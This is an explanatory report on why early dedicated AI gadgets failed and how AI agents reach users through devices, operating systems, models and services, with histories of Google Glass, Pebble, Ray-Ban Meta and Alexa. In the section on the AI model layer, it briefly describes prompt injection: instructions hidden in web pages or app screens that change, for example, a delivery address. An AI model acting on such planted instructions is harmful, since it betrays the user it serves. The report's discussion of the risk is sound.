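# Failed AI devices and how AI agents reach users

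## Dedicated AI devices, and what an agent needs to reach a user

A dedicated AI device is hardware that a company sells mainly as a way to use an AI assistant. Two start-ups released the best-known early ones in 2024. Humane sold the Ai Pin, a small computer that clips to clothes, and Rabbit sold the R1, a pocket-sized handheld. Reviewers panned both, and Humane shut down every Ai Pin in February 2025 after a sale to the computer maker HP. Much larger companies are now following. Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a small gadget for talking to its Muse agent, on December 1, 2026, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans a speaker that may launch in 2027 at more than $300, according to the Bloomberg reporting in Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets*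 covers smart speakers, bag charms and digital work badges.

These companies are really selling an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, acting in apps, websites or accounts on a person's behalf. A chatbot that recommends a taxi firm but can't book the taxi is not an agent in this sense.

Agents can also reach people without new hardware, through platforms such as phone operating systems, app stores and messaging apps, which other companies' software must pass through to reach users. A platform's owner usually sets its defaults, the options users get without choosing anything. If agents spread mainly through the phones and apps people already have, a handful of existing companies would decide which agent most people encounter first and what it may do without asking. They would also control most of the points where anyone can monitor or stop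 it. A successful new device would give some of that power to its maker.

### One taxi, five layers

Ordering a taxi by voice through an AI agent involves a device, an operating system, the agent, an AI model and a taxi service. Google's Gemini assistant on Android phones is a useful example because Google has published a good deal about how it handles such requests. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* gives "Book a ride to the airport" as its sample request.

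**The device** contributes a microphone, a location sensor, a network connection and a way to show the result. Gemini can operate the taxi app this way only on supported phones, which include Google's Pixel 10 phones and Samsung's Galaxy S26. The device maker also strongly influences which assistant opens when the user presses a button. In Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), the user long-presses the power button and speaks to Gemini. If the maker assigned that button to another assistant, the same taxi request would go to another company. The maker could also record whatever the microphone and location sensor pick up.

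**The operating system**, such as Google's Android or Apple's iOS on the iPhone, controls what one piece of software may do to another. To book the taxi through the taxi app's screen, Gemini needs permission to read and operate other apps, which the user can set to always allow, ask every time, or do not allow. Android then runs the taxi app in a virtual window, apart from the rest of the phone, so Gemini can reach only a limited set of apps. An operating system's owner could shut out a rival's agent by withholding that kind of permission, and a better model would not help the rival get around this.

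**The agent** turns the request into a plan and carries it out. It can operate the taxi app in two ways. One is to use a declared action, which is a function that an app publishes for assistants to call directly. A taxi app might publish "request a ride", with fields for the pick-up point and the destination, and the agent would fill them in without opening a screen. The other is screen automation, in which the agent reads the screen and taps or types as a person would. The app's developer doesn't have to publish anything, but the agent has to find its way through menus, photographs and advertisements designed for people.

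Gemini uses a Connected App, Google's term for a service linked to the assistant, wherever one can do the job, and otherwise automates the screen. The reviewer in techyes' *Gemini task automation uber doordash hands on* called screen automation "the most impractical and brittle way to place a pizza order" and considered it a stopgap. Developers could replace it by adopting Android's app functions or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Sameer Samat, Google's head of Android, told the reviewer that Gemini uses screen automation only where both are missing. Developers can keep an action out of both interfaces by not publishing it, but with screen automation the owner of the operating system is the first who can refuse.

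For a request like "get me an Uber home", Gemini opens the app in its virtual window and prepares the ride while the user does something else. It may first ask for missing details and show a plan for approval. The user can watch, take over or stop the task at any time, and makes the final tap to book the ride. That tap is a confirmation step, a point where an agent must ask the user before continuing. Google also has Gemini hand over control for passwords and payment details, and aims to have it ask before messaging the driver.

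As the agent's supplier, Google can restrict what the agent does and for whom. It limits the feature to adults in the United States and Korea, caps the number of requests, and has Gemini turn down prohibited tasks. Google can also change a request unintentionally. It warns that Gemini may tap the wrong thing or even make purchases the user never approved, and it holds the user responsible for these mistakes. If a user asks only for "a taxi", the supplier is also well placed to choose the company. PhoneArena reported before the launch that trained reviewers may look at the screenshots Gemini takes of apps if the user has left the Keep Activity setting on.

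**The AI model** interprets the words and picks each next step. Here Google supplies it too, but a small device maker can rent a model from a larger company, whose rules and prices then apply to every taxi the device maker's customers order. Outsiders can interfere at this point through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, message or app screen so that the model acts on them as if they came from the user. One of Google's own examples is a changed delivery address. If the model runs in a data centre, its operator also receives the request. Tony Fadell, who led the creation of Apple's iPod and now runs the investment firm Build Collective, expects successful agents to run on the device for security reasons, according to RFID世界网's *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026).

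**The taxi service** sets the price, finds the driver and keeps the record of the trip. It can refuse agents by not publishing an action or by blocking them from its app. Connections between assistants and services can also lapse. About a decade ago Apple promised that Siri could request an Uber, but celebsover50's *Gemini Can Now Book You an Uber or Order a DoorDash Meal* reports that Siri just opened the Uber app when asked in 2026. Google withdrew a clunky feature for reordering "my usual" at Starbucks.

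A dedicated device replaces only some of this chain. In *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, Fadell told Edwards (2026) that OpenAI's hardware would probably be a smartphone without the screen, full of sensors. It would send what it gathers over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth through the user's phone to agents in the cloud or in an app. The maker would own the microphone and the location sensor, but would still depend on the phone for the connection and on the taxi company for the taxi.

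### Three explanations of the failures

The simplest explanation for the failures is that the AI models of 2024 were too weak. Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, kept asking his R1 for the latest Yankees score and kept getting the previous day's. Malik (2024) wrote that it could transcribe a hand-drawn spreadsheet, summarise voice notes and control Spotify, but did none of these things well. He forgave it because he thought the early devices pointed to something much better. The stale scores aren't clear evidence of a weak model, though, because they could have come either from the model failing to look for a fresh score or from an out-of-date data feed, which a stronger model would not fix.

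Other critics thought that better software would not have saved the products, because they did nothing that a phone did not do. The reviewer David Pierce called the R1 "a worse and less functional version of your smartphone", and techyes' *Jony ive rabbit r1 humane ai pin* repeats this description. Domus' *The rise of AI gadgets* (2024) argued more generally that a phone's great advantage is that it does so many things in one object, and that phone apps could perform the gadgets' core functions better. Nover wrote the same year that people have shown little interest in wearing technology apart from smartwatches and wireless headphones.

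Fadell takes this side too. At a festival at MIT in autumn 2026, he showed slides of the R1, the Ai Pin and the Limitless Pendant, a wearable AI gadget, and said he had turned down requests for help from all three companies. He thought none of the products met a real need. He also doubted the idea of an assistant. He estimated that fewer than 0.01% of people have ever had a personal assistant, and said it took him years to learn how to use one and to trust that person with his banking.

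Uber's booking figures fit this account. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber's finance chief told analysts agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, offered as a reason that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride by hand. In the same article, Airbnb's Brian Chesky makes nearly the opposite point about holidays, which he says people enjoy planning and do not want to hand over. Both arguments apply to agents in general, including those on phones. If ordering a taxi takes less than a minute, an agent on a phone can save hardly more time than one on a device worn on clothing.

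The third explanation is that the devices failed because the companies that control phones and services withheld access that the devices needed. Fadell told Edwards that OpenAI has to rebuild the location sensor, microphone and camera in its own hardware because "Apple will not allow you to get that out of the phone". This explains why a company would build a device, but it does little to explain why the earlier ones failed. That also depends on the fact that even a gadget with excellent sensors lacks the user's messages, log-ins and payment details, which are held by the company that controls the phone and by services such as Uber.

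Each explanation leads to a different expectation for a device with a much better model, and the models of late 2026 are much better.

| Explanation | What to expect if only the model improves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | The device completes the tasks that the 2024 products botched, and its owners keep using it | The device works well and people abandon it anyway |
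| Nothing beyond a phone | The device works and still ends up in a drawer, since the phone can use the same model | People use it daily for things that their phone already does |
| Withheld access | The device answers questions well but stalls when a task needs somebody else's app, account or data | A device whose maker has no special agreements reliably books, pays and sends messages |

The last two explanations are hard to separate. A device that cannot get into its owner's apps will be worse than a phone because of it, so Pierce's verdict on the R1 is compatible with both. A device with full access that people still did not want, or one with little access that they did want, would help distinguish them. Siri's lost Uber function also complicates the access explanation, because Apple owned the phone, the operating system and the assistant, and that was evidently not enough to keep the function.

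### Limits of the evidence

There are few cases, and commentators keep returning to the same two or three products from the first wave. Most of the detailed reviews date from launch, when the software was at its worst. The word "failed" also covers different outcomes. RFID世界网 lists the R1 among discontinued products, while InternetUA's *Кладовище ШІ* (2026) reports that it has continued to receive updates after its terrible reviews.

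Several things also went wrong at once. InternetUA attributes Humane's closure to poor performance and the risk of battery fires, and the fire risk has nothing to do with AI models, phones or access. We can't tell from one bankrupt or absorbed company how much each fault contributed to its failure.

Most of the numbers come from companies with an interest in them. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are developing their own AI tools, so they have some reason to play down outside agents. The agents Osmonbekov discusses, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had also launched only in September. Uber's count of four rides may be too low, because when Gemini taps through the Uber app on the customer's own phone and the customer confirms the booking, Uber may be unable to tell that ride from an ordinary one.

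## Google Glass, Pebble and the Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Companies had been selling wearable computers for a decade before the Ai Pin, with very different results. Google sold Google Glass, a computer in a spectacle frame, to consumers for less than two years. Pebble, a start-up that made an early smartwatch, sold about two million watches before running short of money. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, are selling in the millions.

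One popular reading is that wearables sell when they do an ordinary job well and work alongside a phone. If so, most wearables that carry AI agents will be phone accessories, and the phone's owner will keep much of the control described above.

### Google Glass

Google showed Glass in 2012 and began shipping it in April 2013 to testers it called Explorers, who each paid $1,500. The first were developers who had ordered it at Google's 2012 conference. Google picked about 8,000 more from people who had posted on social media what they would do with the device. Anyone in the United States could buy one from May 2014.

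Google Glass had a small prism above the right eye that served as its screen. The frame also held a touchpad, a camera and a speaker that sent sound through the skull. After saying "OK Glass", the wearer could take a photograph, record a short video, search the web, get directions or send a message. Glass connected to the internet through Wi-Fi or a phone, and at first directions and text messages worked only with an Android phone running Google's companion app. Because Glass was a phone accessory and Google owned Android, its failure can't be explained by an attempt to replace the phone or by a rival's refusal of access.

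Objections began before the testers had their devices. The 5 Point Café, a bar in Seattle, announced a ban in March 2013, and casinos told gamblers to take Glass off. That June, Canada's privacy commissioner and about three dozen counterparts wrote to Google asking what data Glass collected and how the company would handle facial recognition. Google had already said it would not approve facial recognition apps. In December it added a feature that took a photograph when the wearer winked, without the spoken command or tap that might have alerted people nearby. Two months later it advised testers to ask permission before photographing people.

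US film studios and cinema owners barred recording wearables from auditoriums in October 2014. *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026) dates the cinema rule that now covers Meta's glasses to the same year.

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno held 12 sessions in cafés and interviewed 31 people about an augmented-reality device in use near them. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras mentioned that they were discreet, could record easily and were still rare. People wanted the wearer to ask before recording, and showed interest in devices that would block it. The sample is small, but unlike respondents to most surveys, these people had been near the device. If rarity was part of the problem, some of the discomfort should have faded as sales grew.

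Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) suggests that cameras were only part of the trouble. In response to a question that did not mention recording, 53% of Americans said it would be a change for the worse if most people wore devices or implants that constantly showed them information about the world around them, while 37% said it would be a change for the better.

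*The AT Effect* (Profita, Albaghli, Findlater and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 1,200 people online and found that they considered a head-mounted display more acceptable when it helped a person with a disability. Bystanders, however, usually can't tell whether someone is wearing one for that reason.

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, moved the project out of its research lab and put Tony Fadell, then head of its smart-home company Nest, in charge. Two months later, Astro Teller, who ran the lab, said Google had allowed, and sometimes encouraged, too much attention for what was still a prototype. If he was right, Glass is weaker evidence about the effect of privacy concerns than people often assume, because an unfinished $1,500 device might have failed even without a camera.

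Glass continued as a workplace product for another eight years. X, the renamed research lab, announced an Enterprise Edition in July 2017 and credited it with a 15% gain in efficiency at the logistics company DHL, where warehouse staff read picking instructions on the display. Google released a second version in 2019 for $999. In workplaces, Glass had a defined use, and employers could set the rules on recording. Google still ended sales in March 2023, without giving a detailed reason. The efficiency figure comes from companies with an interest in the product, but even if it is accurate, being useful in warehouses was not enough to keep Glass on sale.

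### Pebble and the Apple Watch

The Pebble watch did an ordinary job, showing the phone's notifications on the wrist. It cost $150 and ran for about a week on a charge. Its founder, Eric Migicovsky, raised $10.3 million from nearly 69,000 backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2012, and the first watches shipped in January 2013. Pebble had sold a million by the end of 2014 and more than two million by the time it closed. In December 2016 Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, bought Pebble's software and other assets but not its watch business. Fitbit later said it paid $23 million.

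Migicovsky has given two accounts that bear on the failure, and they point in different directions. The better-known one dates from 2025, when he was bringing Pebble watches back. In *Apple restricts Pebble from being awesome with iPhones*, he listed what iPhones do not let another company's watch do:

- It cannot send a text message or an iMessage.
- It cannot reply to a notification or act on it, for instance by marking a task as done.
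- It loses its connection to the internet if the user closes the watch's companion app.
- It cannot tell whether the user is already looking at the phone, so it buzzes anyway.

He added that other iPhone apps have great difficulty working with the watch. Android has fewer of these limits, and Apple's own watch isn't subject to them. Apple says the restrictions protect users' messages and other private data. The concern is reasonable, because a watch that can read and answer every message could also be used to spy on someone. The European Commission has since ordered Apple to open some of these functions to other makers' devices.

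Migicovsky's earlier account, *Success and Failure at Pebble* (2022), is mostly about his own decisions. He wrote that Pebble had moved from making something it knew people wanted to making a vaguely defined product it hoped they would want, as it tried to attract buyers interested in productivity and then fitness. This account of why the company closed seems more reliable than the 2025 list, because he was blaming himself and had no new watch to sell. The list explains only why a Pebble paired with an iPhone could never do as much as an Apple Watch.

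Apple released its watch in April 2015 at $349, more than twice the price of the first Pebble. It worked only with an iPhone, but it could answer messages, take calls, make payments and pass requests to Siri. Apple does not publish unit sales, but the research firm Canalys estimated that it shipped about 12 million watches in 2015, several times what Pebble sold in total. Apple's shops, brand and advertising budget must account for some of the difference, so the difference doesn't measure the value of access alone.

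Google's experience shows that owning a phone's operating system doesn't guarantee watch sales. In 2014 it launched Android Wear, a version of Android for watches, and Samsung, LG and Motorola built watches that ran it. Canalys estimated that manufacturers shipped about 720,000 Android Wear watches that year. Pebble, which didn't own a phone operating system, sold its millionth watch at the end of the same year.

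For AI agents, the list of blocked functions matters more than the sales figures. Sending messages and acting on notifications are among the first things people would ask an agent to do, and an agent on a third-party watch would face the same restrictions.

### How many Ray-Ban Meta glasses have sold

Meta's first glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, did badly. They went on sale in September 2021 at $299, with cameras, speakers and microphones in a Ray-Ban frame. In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal Meta document, that the company had sold about 300,000 pairs and that fewer than a tenth were in use each month. Ray-Ban Meta replaced them that October at the same starting price, with a better camera and better sound. Meta added its AI assistant to the glasses over the following months.

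Most of the sales figures come from EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. In February 2025 the company said it had sold two million Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and in July it said sales had more than tripled in a year (UploadVR, 2025). EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than seven million AI glasses in 2025, including Oakley models. The company planned to have the capacity to make ten million pairs a year by the end of 2026.

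Growth has slowed since then:

| Period | What EssilorLuxottica reported | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to early 2025 | 2 million pairs sold | Ray-Ban Meta |
| 2025 | More than 7 million pairs sold | All AI glasses |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue almost doubled in a year | All AI glasses |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue up 20% in a year | AI glasses and Nuance Audio hearing glasses |

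The second-quarter figure is from EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) and the third-quarter figure is from its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). The two figures cover slightly different products, but KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report, confirms that Ray-Ban Meta sales grew more slowly than earlier in the year. Third-quarter growth was also measured against a strong quarter in 2025, when wearables supplied more than four percentage points of the group's 11.7% growth.

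The glasses are still a small part of EssilorLuxottica's business. In the third quarter of 2026, the group grew by 7.2% and its traditional business by more than 6%. With wearables growing at 20%, these rates imply that wearables bring in less than about a tenth of revenue.

Meta's accounts don't show whether the glasses make money, because its Reality Labs division combines them with Quest virtual-reality headsets. In the third quarter of 2025 the division lost $4.4 billion on revenue of $470 million, according to Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* (2025). A year later it had an operating loss of $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), which attributes the 6% fall in revenue to the headsets. EssilorLuxottica said the glasses, along with US tariffs, reduced its 2025 profit margin.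 A start-up would struggle to copy this business because, unlike Meta, it probably couldn't sustain a loss of $4 billion in a quarter.

### What owners do with them, and what the phone does

EssilorLuxottica's half-year report lists the glasses' uses as taking photographs and videos, playing music and podcasts, making calls, messaging, live translation and asking Meta AI about what the wearer can see. Listening seems to be the most common. *Will Ray-Ban Meta's new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?* (Atallah, 2026) reports that Meta's new glasses concentrate on audio, the feature the company says people use most. In Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), the consultancy's analyst, who wears a pair with a camera, uses them mainly for podcasts. He also makes calls on them, because a microphone in the nose piece sits close to his mouth and gives better sound than almost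 any ordinary earbuds. He still considers hands-free photography a core part of what Meta is selling.

Some blind and low-vision people use the glasses' AI for tasks that headphones can't do. Meta (2025) described people who ask the glasses to find things in a room or read food labels, and reported that rehabilitation centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs issue them to veterans. These are Meta's own examples, and it gave no number of users, but they fit the finding by Profita and colleagues that people accept a head-worn device more readily when it assists with a disability.

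The glasses also have to fit comfortably and take the wearer's prescription. In March 2026 the two companies announced frames designed for people with prescriptions, with interchangeable nose pads, adjustable temple tips and support for progressive lenses, and these went on sale in April. The Techsponential analyst owns the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a more expensive model with a screen in one lens, but he mostly keeps it in a drawer because it can't take the progressive lenses he needs.

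The Ray-Ban Meta glasses depend on a phone for much of what they do. The wearer sets them up through Meta's app, and they need the phone for calls, streamed music and the connection to Meta AI. Without it, they can still take photographs and store them for later. Meta (2025) promoted the Display model as a way to check messages and do other everyday tasks "without needing to pull out your phone", though the wearer still carries one.

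Meta has an advantage that Pebble lacked because it owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It has been testing spoken summaries of WhatsApp conversations on the glasses, and it doesn't need Apple or Google to give it access to those messages. This control doesn't extend to other companies' apps. Meta also decides what the buttons do, and the new prescription frames have one that opens Meta AI with a single press, which makes Meta's assistant the default for anyone who buys them. Meta also plans to put its Muse agent on the glasses, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*.

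### The dispute over cameras

Millions of pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses have sold, but the privacy dispute that began with Google Glass continues. Klosowski (2026) argued against the glasses for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans*. More than 70 people, including buyers and people the glasses had recorded, have sued Meta over intimate and sensitive images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026).

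Cinemas, US schools and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement restrict the glasses for unrelated reasons, as Constantin points out. *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) also lists courtrooms. Tom's Guide's *UK weighs ban on Meta Ray-Bans and other smart glasses* reports that the British government is considering a ban over concerns about secret filming. TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?* reports that EU regulators are considering restrictions too.

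Much of the dispute is over a small light on the frame that comes on when the camera records. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended clearer recording indicators. Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018), in *Beyond LED Status Lights*, had already suspected that such lights were too hard to notice, understand and trust. They explored alternatives in eight design sessions and asked 12 experts to assess them. A brighter light would not prevent tampering, however, and in 2025 the news site 404 Media found a hobbyist who would disable the light on a pair of Ray-Ban Metas for $60.

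Facial recognition also came back in 2024, when two Harvard students connected a pair of Ray-Ban Metas to a public face-search service and identified strangers from the video. The recognition ran on other computers, so a rule like Google's ban on facial recognition apps for Glass would not have stopped them. AI agents may work the same way, with the glasses taking the picture and another company deciding what happens to it.

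Meta has responded with two styles of audio glasses that have no camera. They start at $349, according to Fried, only $30 less than the second-generation camera model cost at launch. Meta's own-brand glasses with cameras cost less than the audio ones. Techsponential points out that Meta began designing the audio glasses well before the backlash, apparently to reduce weight and price, so they are only partly a response to critics. They may reassure bystanders who dislike being filmed, but they still have microphones, so they don't address concerns about being overheard.

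Meta is also preparing Private Processing for the glasses, a system that protects data while Meta's servers process it. Techsponential wants the company to go further and guarantee that the glasses cannot record unless someone is wearing them, that they always give notice, and that neither Meta nor its contractors can view the footage.

It is unclear how much the dispute has hurt sales. EssilorLuxottica's share price nearly halved in the year to October 2026, and analysts told Reuters that the worries included privacy, the company's governance and sales expectations. But revenue from the glasses was still growing. Bans on wearing them in particular places may do little to deter people who mostly use them to listen to podcasts.

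### Does an ordinary job beside a phone explain the sales?

The Ray-Ban Meta fits the claim well. So does the Apple Watch. The trouble is that several products that sold poorly fit it too.

Ray-Ban Stories are the most awkward case for this explanation. They had the same famous frame as their 2023 successor, cost the same, and also took photographs, played music and relied on a phone, yet most buyers stopped using them. They may have failed because they did the job badly, and the improvements in the 2023 model support that. But the explanation then depends almost entirely on what counts as doing the job well, and it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever sold must have worked well. Figures on how many owners still wear their glasses would be a better test, but neither company publishes them for the current models, and the Stories figures came from a leak.

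Pebble also meets both conditions. It did a simple job well enough to sell a million watches and worked with iPhones and Android phones, but the company still could not stay in business. Doing an ordinary job beside a phone may attract the first customers without protecting a small company once the company that controls the phone sells a better-connected version of the same device.

Price and access to shops are another possible explanation. Glass cost five times as much as the first Ray-Ban Meta, and there were few places to try it. EssilorLuxottica and its franchisees had 19,686 stores in June 2026, many of them opticians where customers already bought glasses. Humane and Rabbit had no comparable network. Without one, a start-up could make equally useful glasses and sell far fewer.

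The Display model is the best evidence that people will also buy less ordinary glasses. It costs $799, and Meta reported that shops sold most of their stock within 48 hours in 2025. Techsponential described it as sold out almost ever since. But Meta has not published how many it made, so it may have sold out only because there were few to sell.

The claim therefore describes what most buyers want from a wearable better than it predicts which company will succeed. It is also little help in judging demand for agents, because people who buy glasses to hear podcasts have not asked for software that books taxis, although Meta can send it to their glasses in an update. Google expects to release its own glasses, with Gemini, by the end of 2026. Because it controls Android, its glasses could have the access to messages and apps that Meta can get only for services it owns. If they sell no better than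 the Android Wear watches did, that access will seem less important than the frames and the shops that sell them.

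## Amazon's Alexa and the first voice assistants

Amazon had advantages over the start-ups when it made the Echo, a speaker that people operate by talking to Amazon's assistant Alexa. It had its own shop to sell the Echo in, enough money to absorb years of losses, and no need for Apple's or Google's permission to put a microphone in a kitchen. The Echo and its successors sold in very large numbers, and most owners used them to play music, set timers and switch on lights. Amazon has spent the past three years trying to get people to do more with them.

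### Sales and losses

Amazon released the Echo in November 2014, by invitation only. It cost $199, or $99 for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and entertainment subscription. Anyone in the United States could buy one from the following June. By late 2016 a smaller model, the Echo Dot, cost $50.

In January 2019 Amazon's head of devices told The Verge that customers had bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Fortune (2024) put the total at half a billion by the middle of 2024, and Amazon (2025) reported more than 600 million. These totals include products other than speakers, such as televisions, and many households own several, so the number of people who use Alexa is much smaller.

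The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, citing internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure covers Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells as well as Alexa. Business Insider had reported in 2022 that the hardware team was on course to lose about $10 billion that year.

Inside Retail explains that Amazon accepted the losses because it hoped Alexa would lead people to spend more in its online store. According to the Journal, managers used a measure called "downstream impact", which credited a device with what its owner later spent with Amazon. Such a measure can overstate a device's effect, because people who buy an Echo may already be keen Amazon customers.

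### How the older Alexa handled a request

Until 2025 a request to Alexa went through four steps:

1. A small program on the speaker listened for the wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detected the word, the speaker began sending sound to Amazon's servers.
2. Speech recognition software on the servers turned the sound into text.
3. Another program matched the text to one of a fixed set of intents, each of which stood for something Alexa could do. It also picked out the details, called slots. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched a timer intent with a slot for the length.
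4. If the intent belonged to another company's service, Amazon sent the intent and the slots to that company's server. The server did the work and returned a reply for Alexa to read out.

Amazon called these outside services skills and opened Alexa to their developers in June 2015. Uber published a skill the next year. A customer turned it on in the Alexa app, linked an Uber account and could then say "Alexa, ask Uber to request a ride". Skills were an early kind of declared action. The developer listed the intents, the slots and sample sentences for each intent, and Alexa could use the service only for those intents.

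Even Amazon found it laborious to add tasks to Alexa. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, explained in The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) that timers, Spotify and living-room lamps each needed different tools and connections, and engineers had to program them one at a time. Combining two services was even harder. Someone who wanted a restaurant table and a taxi to get there had to ask two skills separately, because the skills weren't connected.

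Customers also had trouble finding out what Alexa could do. A speaker without a screen can't display its apps as a phone does, so users had to know that a skill existed, remember its name and phrase the request in a way its developer had foreseen. VoiceLabs, an analytics company, reported in January 2017 that 69% of the more than 7,000 skills had one customer review or none. It also found that someone who tried a voice app had a 3% chance of still using it in the second week.

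Skill names were also unreliable. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch et al., 2021) examined about 90,000 skills and found thousands in the US store that shared a name with at least one other. It also showed that a developer could publish under another company's name and change how a skill behaved after Amazon had approved it. Amazon's review was therefore a weak check, because it covered the skill as submitted but not the server that later answered customers.

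Home control avoided most of these problems. Amazon wrote the standard intents for lights, plugs and locks itself, and manufacturers connected their products to those intents. Customers could say "turn off the kitchen light" without naming the company that made the bulb.

### What people asked for

Amazon and Google let owners see a record of their past requests, and researchers asked volunteers to share these records. Sciuto and colleagues (2018) collected 278,654 commands from 75 Alexa users. Bentley and colleagues (2018) collected 65,499 commands from 88 homes with Google's rival speaker, the Google Home, over an average of 110 days. Ammari and colleagues (2019) combined those Google Home records with 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and interviewed 19 users.

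The most common requests in the combined records were for music, information and control of home devices. Google Home households averaged roughly seven requests a day, so people were still using their speakers. Over time, owners' commands grew longer in some categories as they tried new phrasings, but Bentley and colleagues found that they explored few new topics.

The volunteers had all kept their speakers long enough to have a history worth sharing, which probably makes the samples too favourable. Amazon's internal figures, which Bloomberg obtained in 2021, do not have that problem. They showed that, in some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week. Within three hours of switching the device on, new users had typically discovered half of the features they would ever use.

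Newer totals from Japan suggest that habits changed little. When it launched its rebuilt assistant there, Amazon (2026) reported that Japanese customers had used Alexa in the previous 12 months for 410 million questions, 270 million weather checks and more than 2.6 billion smart home actions. Amazon did not say whether the smart home total includes lights that switch on according to a schedule, which would inflate it.

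### Buying by voice

Forecasters expected shopping to pay for the speakers. In early 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted that voice shopping would reach $40 billion a year by 2022. That August The Information reported, citing people briefed on internal figures, that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year. About 90% of those buyers had not bought by voice again.

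Voice also gave Amazon unusual influence over what people bought, because a speaker can comfortably read out only one or two products. When the consultancy Bain tested this in 2017, Alexa suggested Amazon's own brand first 17% of the time in categories where Amazon sold one, although that brand made up about 2% of sales.

People probably made so little use of Alexa for shopping because they want to see what they are buying, compare prices and read reviews. They can do all of that on a phone, but most Echos had no screen. Withheld access cannot explain the low use, because Amazon owned the speaker, the assistant and the shop, and already had the customer's address and payment details.

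### Cortana

Microsoft released Cortana, an assistant named after a character in its Halo games, in April 2014, the same month it completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business. Cortana first appeared on Windows Phone, Microsoft's operating system for phones. Windows phones never took much more than 3% of worldwide sales. Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion in 2015, mostly on the Nokia deal, and by early 2016 the research firm Gartner put the phones' share below 1%.

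Microsoft then tried other ways to reach people, putting Cortana on the taskbar of Windows 10 PCs in July 2015 and releasing iPhone and Android apps that December. Apple reserved the iPhone's assistant button and wake word for Siri, so people had to open the Cortana app before they could talk to it. Harman Kardon began selling a Cortana speaker for $199 in October 2017, three years after the first Echo.

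In January 2019 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company no longer saw Cortana as a competitor to Alexa and wanted it to be available through rival assistants. Microsoft closed Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and retired its Windows app in 2023.

The loss of the phone market explains only part of this. On PCs, Microsoft owned the operating system and made Cortana the default, and it reported more than 140 million monthly users in 2017. But many of them may only have typed a search into the taskbar, which would make that figure a poor measure of interest in the assistant. Microsoft could decide which assistant PC users saw first, but that did not make them want one, since someone sitting at a keyboard has little reason to speak a request.

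### Alexa+

In September 2023, Amazon demonstrated an Alexa based on a large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. Nine months later, Fortune found that customers' devices still ran the old assistant. Language models work with probabilities, and Rausch told The Star that this made Alexa more creative but less reliable, as well as slow. Some Alexa gadgets stopped working in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025).

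Amazon announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and gave it to customers gradually. Tens of millions joined the trial, according to the company's post on the full US release in February 2026, in which Amazon (2026) set out three ways to get it:

- Prime members pay nothing extra.
- Other customers pay $19.99 a month for the full service.
- Anyone can use a limited text version free on the Alexa website and in the Alexa app.

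Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* reports that Amazon had begun upgrading Prime members automatically in mid-January. Millions of speakers bought years earlier received a different assistant without their owners choosing it. In March 2025, Amazon had already removed an option on some Echo models to process speech on the device and keep recordings off its servers.

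By the end of October 2026, Alexa+ was available in 13 countries, but it had moved beyond the trial stage only in the United States and Canada. Amazon plans to add more than ten countries in 2027.

Alexa+ uses models from Amazon and from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Instead of skills, it has what Amazon calls "experts", sets of tools and instructions for particular kinds of task. The model chooses an expert based on the user's request, so the user doesn't have to remember a skill's name or its set phrases. According to Amazon's launch post, Alexa+ can order meals from Uber Eats and Grubhub, reserve tables through OpenTable and book appointments through Vagaro. These connections depend on agreements in each country. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan, restaurant booking and food delivery were still only planned.

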